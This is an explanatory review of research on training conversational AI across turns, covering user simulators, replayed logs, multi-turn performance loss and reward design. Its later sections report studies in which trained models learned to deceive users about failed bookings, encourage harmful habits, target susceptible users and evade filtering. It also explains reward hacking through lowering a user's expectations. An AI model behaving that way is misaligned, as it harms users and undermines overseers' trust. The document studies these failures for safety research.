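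| Too agreeable: accepts wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.76 | Ask |

The agreeable user can also have the opposite effect and teach the model to guess. In the table, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the model gets no second chance if the user never corrects a mistake. If the reward instead depended on whether the user seems satisfied, any answer would earn 1 immediately.

If simulated users write too clearly, the model gets little practice at handling vague or misspelled messages, or at noticing that it has misunderstood one.

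Training compares replies to the same transcript, so a simulator error that adds the same amount to the value of every reply does no harm, because the order of the replies stays the same. A simulator can therefore make every task too easy and still lead training to favor the right reply. Matching people's average success rate doesn't guarantee this, because the simulator can still rank the replies in the wrong order.

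### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to consider where its replies lead. They score a reply as follows:

1. The model replies to the transcript so far.
2. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. The software samples three such continuations.
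3. Each resulting conversation gets a score for the task (such as whether the final answer is correct), plus a language model's rating of engagement from 0 to 1, minus a charge for length of at most 1.
4. The average of the three scores is the reward for the reply.

This average estimates the reply's Q-value but leaves out anything more than two turns ahead. Wu and colleagues used it to select conversations for imitation, to build preference pairs for DPO, and as the reward in PPO. They say that earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, learn only correlations between replies and outcomes. That is unfair to REFUEL, which also continues one transcript from two different replies.

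The simulated user is prompted to start with vague or incomplete requests and to provide the necessary information if the assistant asks. This is the overly cooperative user in the table, and both instructions make the assistant's questions more valuable.

The simulated tests covered writing a document, writing code and solving mathematics problems. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained with DPO on new conversations.

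| | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: similarity to the target article (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, average of the three tasks (0–100) | 37 | 47 | 68 |

The paper's reported 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. CollabLLM solved 33 of 200 math problems and the prompted model solved 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but the judge's instructions reserve the top score for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the training reward included a similar rating.

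The best evidence for looking ahead comes from comparing rewards on the document task. Rewards that included continuations of the conversation led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than three rewards based on the immediate reply. One of those three differed from the full reward only in leaving out the continuations.

CollabLLM also learned to ask too often. Wu and colleagues gave the coding-trained version reading-comprehension questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, up from 10%. Training with a simulated user who answers every question does little to discourage unnecessary ones.

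### CollabLLM's trial with people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, without knowing which one, and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document "very good" (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. This difference of 17.6 percentage points matches the 17.6% increase in satisfaction that the paper reports. CollabLLM's users were also more likely than the original model's to find the assistant highly engaging (63.8% compared with 42.6%). They finished 10.4% faster than users of the original model and 15.6% faster than users of the prompted one. Between turns six and nine, ratings of the original model fell, while ratings of CollabLLM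 and the prompted model rose.

The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people. At those sizes, a difference of 17.6 points has a standard error of about 9, so it is at the edge of what chance could explain. The trial also compared CollabLLM only with models that had no further training, so it can't separate the effect of looking ahead from that of extra training on similar tasks. Participants had to complete at least eight turns, so they couldn't respond to an annoying question by leaving before then. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

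### Changing only the simulator

In a later trial, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulator matters to people. For *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, they used GRPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model in conversations of up to five turns, each copy with a different simulated user but the same judges and scoring rules. All four simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three role-played a user from written instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the user messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models.

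In the trial, 283 people did the same three kinds of writing task as in CollabLLM's trial. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from it. The table also shows results on WildBench, where a model writes the last reply in a recorded conversation, and results with a simulator fine-tuned on later conversations that none of the models had been trained on. The starting model scored 61.1 with that simulator.

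| Training | WildBench win rate against the starting model | Score with the unseen simulator (0–100) | People's choice over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 55.4% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-playing user, real opening messages | 59.9% | 74.7 | – |
| Role-playing user with a persona | 61.3% | 76.8 | – |
| User fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% | 82.8 | 58.1% |
| Single replies to recorded conversations | 67.9% | 80.9 | – |

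Training with the basic role-playing user raised the model's score in conversations with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5, but people showed no preference for the trained model over the starting model (95% interval: 46.5% to 54.9%). People preferred the model trained with the fine-tuned user to the starting model, and chose it over the model trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

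Even with simulators based on human data, the role-play-trained model scored about 12 points higher than the starting model, an improvement that people didn't notice. The simulators may not be the only cause of this gap. The judges that scored these conversations were also used in training, so the model may have learned to produce what those judges score highly.

Suh and colleagues' result for role-play conflicts with CollabLLM's. Both teams told a language model to act as a user who gives few details, but only CollabLLM did better with people. The two studies used different models, simulators, rewards and measurements. CollabLLM's participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at a time. They might therefore have picked a finished draft over a useful question, as raters of single replies tend to do. Their conversations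 also mixed replies from both assistants, so neither assistant was continuing a conversation that contained only its own earlier replies.

The human trial doesn't fully isolate the value of realistic reactions, because the fine-tuned user's conversations began with real opening messages while the basic role-playing user invented its own. On WildBench, using real openings alone closed about a third of the gap between the two.

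Single-reply training on recorded conversations (the last row of the table) did better on WildBench than multi-turn training with any of the role-playing users, and about as well as multi-turn training with the fine-tuned user. It has an advantage on WildBench, where the model also writes one reply to a recorded history. In live simulated conversations, the model trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-reply model. People did not compare these two models, so the trial doesn't show which one they would prefer.

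A stronger language model isn't always a better simulated user. Replacing the persona simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the WildBench win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger persona simulator writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned simulator imitates people more accurately.

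### What simulators copy from people

Researchers now build user simulators by training models to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's. UserLM-8B, an early example, sounded natural but often strayed from its task or stopped too soon. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) added reinforcement learning to produce UserLM-2.0. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers of businesses on a mobile app, and *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated Chinese-speaking users in six domains. MIMESIS, from Phan and colleagues, simulates users for training agents.

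All of these imitate people's wording, but they differ in what else they match:

| Simulator | Course of the conversation | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user | Learned by imitation | When people stopped writing |
| UserLM-2.0 | How much of the aim comes out at each turn | When the whole aim has come out |
| MIMESIS | How users give information and pace themselves | How often one agent succeeds |
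| TRACER | Changes in the customer's interest | Number of turns, and whether the customer leaves contact details |
| MUSE | Consistency with a profile, as scored by a model | – |

In the conversations that Gul and colleagues compared, real users revealed 56% of their aim in the first message, while two commercial-scale models playing users revealed 70–77%. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the human pattern. It was trained with rewards for covering the aim and for writing messages that a detector classified as real. The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to exploit a fixed one.

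The researchers counted a conversation as usable if it ended properly, avoided basic errors, covered at least 80% of the aim and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors. By that measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8B, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 was much harder to fool. It gave the simulator's conversations an average 9% probability of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning.

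UserLM-2.0 loses reward if it stops before stating every part of its aim, so training discourages it from giving up halfway. Real users do give up, but the logs don't show this, because Gul and colleagues, like Suh and colleagues, had a language model infer each user's aim from the conversation. If a runner with a sore knee wanted advice about Saturday's race but left before mentioning it, the inferred aim wouldn't include the race and the conversation would look complete. A simulator can therefore learn when people stop without learning whether they were satisfied.

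TRACER's data include a clearer sign of success, because the business wants the customer to leave contact details. Real customers did so in 51% of conversations. General-purpose models playing the customer did so in 6% to 80%, depending on the model, and models designed for role-play in 10% to 26%. TRACER's reward compares the simulated customer's level of interest with a real customer's, both at the end and over the course of the conversation. TRACER predicted which customers would leave their details better than the strongest alternative, by 11.4 points on F1, a standard accuracy measure, and human judges could barely tell its conversations from real ones. However, the levels of interest are estimates that a language model made after reading each full conversation.

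Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS to show difficult behaviour, such as hiding its standards and refusing to clarify. Telling a model to be difficult may not work, because research they cite on another benchmark, RealUserSim, found that such instructions produce exaggerated behaviour that varies with the underlying model. They therefore rewarded MIMESIS for showing the behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment. On RealUserSim, it matched people's exchange of information much better than the strongest commercial model did (91.3 against 69.5 out of 100).

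Agents trained with MIMESIS also outscored agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. They scored higher with all nine simulated users that neither group had used in training, which makes it unlikely that the MIMESIS-trained agents had learned only the quirks of one simulator. This is weaker evidence that they would do better with people, since the role-play-trained model in Suh and colleagues' study also improved with unfamiliar simulators but not with people.

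People and simulators broadly agree on EIBench's ranking of assistants, which supports using a simulator to compare existing models. Training is a harder test of the simulator, because searching for replies that score well tends to turn up the simulator's mistakes.

### Reactions to replies that nobody gave

A conversation log contains people's reactions only to the replies they received, so a simulator can match the log closely and still be wrong about how people would react to other replies.

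Suppose 2% of the assistant's replies in a log are clarifying questions, and 30% of people leave after one but only 10% of simulated users do. If the simulator matches people exactly after all other replies, its overall leaving rate is off by just 0.4 percentage points, and its wording, timing and average outcomes could all look excellent. But in the ambiguous-request example, a model trained with it would learn to ask a clarifying question, even though answering is better if 30% of users leave.

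Most checks on these simulators rely on recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations and compared each simulated message with the person's actual next message. Similarity in meaning, message length and the decision to stop broadly tracked the quality of the trained assistants, but similarity in word length and capitalization did not. Liu and colleagues developed MUSE's user profiles by simulating conversations in which the assistant had access to the original dialogue and followed the same strategy.

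The detectors for UserLM-2.0 read only the user's messages, because differences in the assistants' style would have revealed which conversations were simulated. A simulated user could ignore the assistant's questions and still pass, as long as its own messages seemed natural in sequence. Gul and colleagues also used a single assistant model for both training and testing, and recommend a wider range of assistants.

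Chen and colleagues use TRACER, which simulates customers, to compare language models as salespeople. They find that better-quality replies don't necessarily persuade more simulated customers to leave their details. But TRACER was trained on recorded conversations between customers and the businesses' own service agents, and then with one fixed assistant. Whether the finding holds for people depends on how real customers would react to sales talk quite different from what was recorded.

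Phan and colleagues' comparison of success rates is more relevant to training because it measures the result of whole conversations. With the same agent, every purpose-built simulator they tested, including their own, produced a success rate within 10.3 points of the rate with real people, closer than any off-the-shelf model. But this is an average for one agent. A more direct test would randomly give people in similar situations one of two replies, do the same with the simulator, and compare how much the reply changes what happens next in each case.

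The problem can grow during training. Suh and colleagues warn that as the assistant changes, it may lead conversations into situations missing from the simulator's human data. This is another case of covariate shift, here on the user's side of the conversation. The simulator's messages may then become unrealistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit them.

One suggestion is to start each simulation from a real transcript and continue for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But a very short continuation may end before a clarifying question has led to a better answer. Another option is to have people talk to the updated assistant periodically and retrain the simulator on their responses. Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 simulated conversations in each training run, so people could supply only a small share, and even that would bring back some of the cost that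 simulation was meant to avoid.

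## What recorded conversations and tests of released models show

Researchers studying logs of real conversations have found that in ordinary chats, a model often needs little of the earlier conversation to reply well. But models do much worse on a task when the user spreads the instructions over several messages instead of giving them all at once.

### Cutting the history of ordinary chats

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 conversations of five to ten turns from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of people's chats with language models. At each turn after the first, four models answered the recorded user message with different amounts of the earlier conversation in context. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.2. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one that the same model had written from the full history.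 One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's quality judgments and agreed with 74.

| What the model saw besides the current message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably well |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Earlier user messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
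| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here because it includes cases where the shorter history did worse, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Even so, the summaries often did better than the full text. Models that could see their old replies tended to repeat material from them. With summaries, their typical reply was about 25% shorter.

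Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the later user messages by how much they relied on the conversation. It classified 36.4% as stand-alone, 30.5% as giving specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and 33.1% as referring back without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response". In the two models they examined, removing the earlier replies made little difference on stand-alone messages, and most of the harm was on the other two kinds.

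The main test used recorded histories, so the earlier replies came from other models. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, two of the four models did better without them. The other two, including GPT-5.2, still wrote better answers when they could see their earlier replies. A test on recorded histories can therefore produce different results from a test on on-policy histories.

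### Messages that stand alone but still depend on the reply

The 36.4% figure measures only whether a model needs the history to answer a message. It is not the share of turns for which last-turn training is safe, because safety also requires that the user would have sent the same message whatever the model had said before.

One user in the logs asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film, then for a description of an unmade Wes Anderson film. The second request makes sense by itself, but the user might not have made it if the first answer had been dull. Similarly, the runner with the sore knee might ask "Which shoes should I buy?" after being told to rest, but not after being asked about swelling.

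The share of messages that don't depend on the model's replies could therefore be well below 36.4%. It could also be higher, because someone can paste in a text and ask prepared questions that refer back to it without reacting to the model's answers.

### Errors carried forward from earlier replies

A reply can also affect later turns without any reaction from the user, because it stays in the model's context. Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for mistakes and habits that spread this way. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for them in GPT-5.2's replies to 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), and 59 of the conversations had at least one. The three most common kinds were:

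- following an earlier task or assumption instead of the user's latest instruction (39 cases)
- reusing code that was wrong or no longer suitable (30 cases)
- repeating an invented fact (27 cases)

In one conversation, a user asked for a plot made with a technique called UMAP and later switched to a different technique, writing "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept a setting from the UMAP version that, according to Huang and colleagues, doesn't work with the t-SNE software.

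To check whether long contexts alone cause such errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies in these 96 cases with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and all 96 errors disappeared. This result was close to guaranteed, because a model can't carry over an error from text that doesn't contain it. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

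### Revealing a task one piece at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform when a task arrives in pieces. The study split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into several short statements that together contain the same information. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before receiving the message about melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

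GPT-4o-mini played the user. It chose the next piece to suit the conversation so far and reworded it, but never revealed more than one piece per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. As a control, each model also received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

They tested 15 models, with ten conversations for each instruction and condition. Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time, and the average fall was 39%. With the list, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test:

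| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarizing documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed at the missing details and then relied on those guesses. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, so extra reasoning didn't prevent the decline.

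A further experiment shows that earlier turns hurt performance even when the model has all the information. After sending the last piece, the user repeated every piece in one final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 in the control, which gave the same information in a single message. The earlier conversation was the main difference between the two conditions.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the fall to unreliability and only a small part to lost ability. A model's 90th-percentile score over ten attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Part of this contrast comes from how they measured it. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. If a model goes from ten successes in ten attempts to six, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and its 10th percentile drops to 0. The whole decline then counts as unreliability,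 even if the model has become worse at the task.

The researchers expect real conversations to go worse than these simulated ones, because the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs and never gives up. But real users can point out a wrong answer, and most don't limit themselves to one fact per message, which could make real conversations go better. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

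### Repeats on newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy in multi-turn conversations, but less than earlier ones did. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found a fall of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% as relative to the single-message list, whereas the original 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the earlier fall would be about 36%.

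Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss.

These losses aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and its average loss in Laban and colleagues' results works out at about 0.28. In the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which suggests real but limited progress.

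Li and colleagues then asked how much of the loss comes from the models' own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. On a smaller sample, repeating the word until it matched the length of the original reply worked equally well, so the gain didn't come from a shorter context.

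That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting up the task had lowered the score. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, since each conversation got about six new attempts. The researchers reran the tests behind 60 of the largest effects twice more, and only 43 came out the same way every time, even though the researchers had set the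 models to be as predictable as possible.

A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to how much replacing it helped. A credit-assignment rule that weights turns only by their position, as DMPO does, therefore could not identify the harmful replies.

Scores also fall when the questions come from real people. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses threads of questions from patients, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and the benchmark has no single-message version of the same questions to rule this out.

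### Why both findings can be right

Huang and colleagues sampled ordinary chat, where many messages start something new. Laban and colleagues built tasks in which a model can't find the right answer until it has combined all the messages. They also tried one task without that property, translating a document that the user sent two sentences at a time. Neither of the two models they tested did worse this way than when it received the whole document at once.

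The two studies also make different comparisons. Laban and colleagues compare a task given in pieces with the same task given in one message, while Huang and colleagues compare a long history with a short one at the same point in the same conversation. Their comparison would not detect confusion that was equal with both histories. The studies agree where they overlap. On Laban and colleagues' mathematics tasks, Huang and colleagues found that models recovered part of the lost accuracy when the software hid the models' earlier replies.

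How much a developer could gain from training across turns therefore depends on how people use the model. When users ask separate questions on a shared topic, there is little to gain, except through the effect of each answer on what the user asks next. The potential gain is much larger when users specify a task gradually, because an early guess by the model can spoil the final result.

### Safeguards in long conversations

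In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, when a user mentions suicidal intent, the model may correctly point to a crisis line at first, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

This result differs from what Laban and colleagues found, because the models they tested already did worse when a task took only two messages. Covariate shift could explain it, if few histories in safety training were as long as these conversations. Errors carried forward could also explain it, since once a model has given way, its concession remains in its input for the rest of the conversation.

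To tell these apart, a tester could make the same request at the start of a conversation, after a long harmless one, and after an equally long one in which the model had already made concessions. The model under test would have to write its own side of those conversations, because another model's concessions might not affect it in the same way.

### Replaying a log keeps the user's side fixed

Huang et al. and Li et al. changed the model's side of a conversation and kept the user's messages as they were. This is a sound way to test what a model writes after a given history. As Li et al. note, it can't show how the conversation would have gone, because a real user might have written something else after a different reply.

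For example, if a researcher replaces the advice to rest with a question about swelling, the question looks useless because the runner never answers it in the recording. Replay can also hide the damage a bad reply would do. If the researcher replaces the advice with an insult, the runner in the recording stays just as polite.

Huang and colleagues used only conversations with at least five turns, so their sample leaves out users who gave up after one or two bad replies.

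In principle, a developer can estimate how a new policy would perform without inventing any user messages. The method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to logged conversations that the new policy is more likely to produce. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, set it out for agents. With $\pi$ as the old policy and $\pi'$ as the new one, the user's response probabilities cancel and the weight of a conversation is

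$$w(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi'(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}.$$

If the old model asked a certain clarifying question 2% of the time and the new one asks it 50% of the time, each logged conversation with that question gets a weight of 25. A conversation with two such turns gets a weight of 625. If the old model never asked the question, the log has no conversations containing it to reweight.

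Liu and colleagues note that these weights grow exponentially with length, which makes the method impractical over many turns. Free text makes this worse, because the weights depend on the exact wording of each reply. Suppose the new model gives every token of a logged 200-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old model did. The weight for that reply is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. Most of the log then gets almost no weight, and the estimate depends on a handful of conversations. The developer also needs the old model's probabilities, which a log of text doesn't contain.

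Liu and colleagues therefore train a model of how the environment responds and let the new agent act in that model instead. Their main example is online shopping, where the environment returns web pages. In a chat, the environment is the user, so the same approach would produce another user simulator, limited by the same log.

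## Whether training across turns rewards influencing the user

A clarifying question gets its credit from what the user writes next, and training on Q-values is the correct way to assign that credit. But the same calculation rewards any reply that makes the user's later reactions more favourable, whether by solving the user's problem or by changing what the user expects.

### Preferences that the model can change

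Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to people whose preferences change. Alongside the ordinary state $s$, their version has a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can alter both, so the transition probabilities are

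$$T(s_{h+1},\theta_{h+1}\mid s_h,\theta_h,y_h),$$

and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The same reply in the same state can therefore be good according to one $\theta$ and bad according to another.

Suppose the runner with the sore knee has a two-turn conversation with the model and rates each reply from 0 to 1. The model can start with an exercise plan, or it can say that most people the runner's age just live with sore knees. Saying this disappoints the runner a little, but it lowers their expectations so much that a generic list of stretches in the next turn gets nearly full marks.

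| First reply | Rating of first reply | Rating of second reply | Total | Total by the runner's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise plan | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| "Most people your age live with it" | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.7 |

If training adds up the ratings as they arrive, lowering the runner's expectations earns the most reward, although the knee is no better. The runner rates sincerely, and the Q-values are correct. The problem is that the runner's standards at each turn determine that turn's reward, which Carroll and colleagues call the *real-time reward*.

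Putting $\theta$ into the state would restore the Markov condition, but the developer would still have to choose which $R_\theta$ to maximize. By the runner's original standards, the exercise plan scores 1.3 and lowering expectations scores 0.7. If the runner judges the whole conversation at the end, having accepted that the knee will always hurt, they may see the first reply as honest and give it 0.9, which brings the total for lowering expectations to 1.85. If the resigned runner would also find an exercise plan pointless, no policy is best by both sets of standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem *normatively ambiguous*.

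### Earlier or later preferences

Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why judging a model by the user's original preferences can go wrong, even though it seems the natural way to avoid rewarding the model for changing them. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. If only her first preference counts, the assistant must refuse even if she has changed her mind. In another, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

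Scoring a model by a person's original preferences can also reward it for changing that person. For example, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes how well his original ambition is fulfilled would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Later preferences have a more obvious flaw, because influencing the person also changes the preferences used to judge the system. Carroll and colleagues think that scoring everything by the person's final preferences places no limit on how a system may change them. They regard standard RLHF as similar, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

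They compare eight objectives. One requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which would rule out much of the influence a tutor or therapist is meant to have. Another permits influence only when every version of the person the system could produce would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In some of their examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. None of the eight both avoids bad influence and leaves the system free to be useful in every case.

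Some of the training tasks described earlier are designed to reward influence. EIBench scores how much a simulated user's mood improves, and the persuasion task in UserRL scores how far an opinion moves. A developer may have good reasons for using either task, but a model that does well on either has learned to change $\theta$.

### What models learned from simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users reward the wrong things. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, in four kinds of conversation. In most of them, the same model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

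| Conversation | Turns | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful habit, as in therapy | 1 | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | 2 | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | 2 | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
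| Discussing politics | 1 | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

After each round of conversations, the researchers took the sixteenth with the highest scores as good examples and the sixteenth with the lowest as bad ones. They then trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely, without needing pairs. Credit went to whole conversations. Every reply in a high-scoring conversation became a good example, including any that had earned a low rating itself. (One passage of the paper says a conversation's score is the sum of its ratings and another says it is the average. The sum would also favour longer conversations.)

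The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible. The others gave low ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users and give the rest sensible advice. The highest-scoring policy treats the two groups differently, so making the susceptible group smaller does not remove the incentive.

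Susceptible users are harder to identify when they make up a smaller share of all users. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is susceptible is above 62.5%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model needs a clue that is about 80 times as common among them as among others. The experiment provided such a clue in each user's written background, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

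The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were susceptible, the model learned to target people whose favourite colour was red when that was the only difference in their backgrounds. A model can apparently also use an early exchange to find out whom it is talking to, whether for good or harmful purposes. When the opening message gave only a faint clue, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but could do so easily in two. When the openings were identical, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was susceptible, it behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

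Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

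These results show what a model can learn from deliberately bad ratings. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, not people, and told them what to reward. They concede that some of the set-ups are unrealistic, such as a harmful choice that reliably puts the user in a good mood.

The study is also weak evidence about training across turns. Its main result on targeting came from conversations with a single reply, where rewarding the conversation is the same as rewarding the reply. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not rise much above its level with one or two steps. They attribute this to their optimizer and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the results are equally consistent with bad ratings mattering more than the number of turns.

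### An objective that ends with the reply

Lowering the runner's expectations increased the reward only in the second turn. If the first reply is credited only with the first turn's reward, the exercise plan scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, and the model gains nothing from changing what the runner expects. This is the basic argument for a short horizon, and it holds even if nobody notices the manipulation.

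*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this case into a training method. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through a plan that its developers would not want, and no single step of the plan would have earned the score alone. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, but that fails if the plan is too subtle for them to recognize.

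An objective that counts only the immediate score also gives no credit to a useful clarifying question. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) therefore adds a second term:

$$\text{ordinary training:}\quad r(s_h,y_h)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big],\qquad\text{MONA:}\quad r^{I}(s_h,y_h)+r^{A}(s_h,y_h).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or a research team. In MONA, the second term comes from what the overseer expects to happen after the action, rather than from what did happen, as in ordinary training.

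The two agree if the overseer predicts perfectly and wants what the reward measures. They differ when a plan works for reasons the overseer cannot see or would not accept. In the runner example, an overseer who judges by the original standards might predict 0.7 for the turn after the exercise plan and 0.2 for the turn after "Most people your age live with it". The totals are then 1.3 and 0.7, and the 0.95 that the resigned runner would have given is not used.

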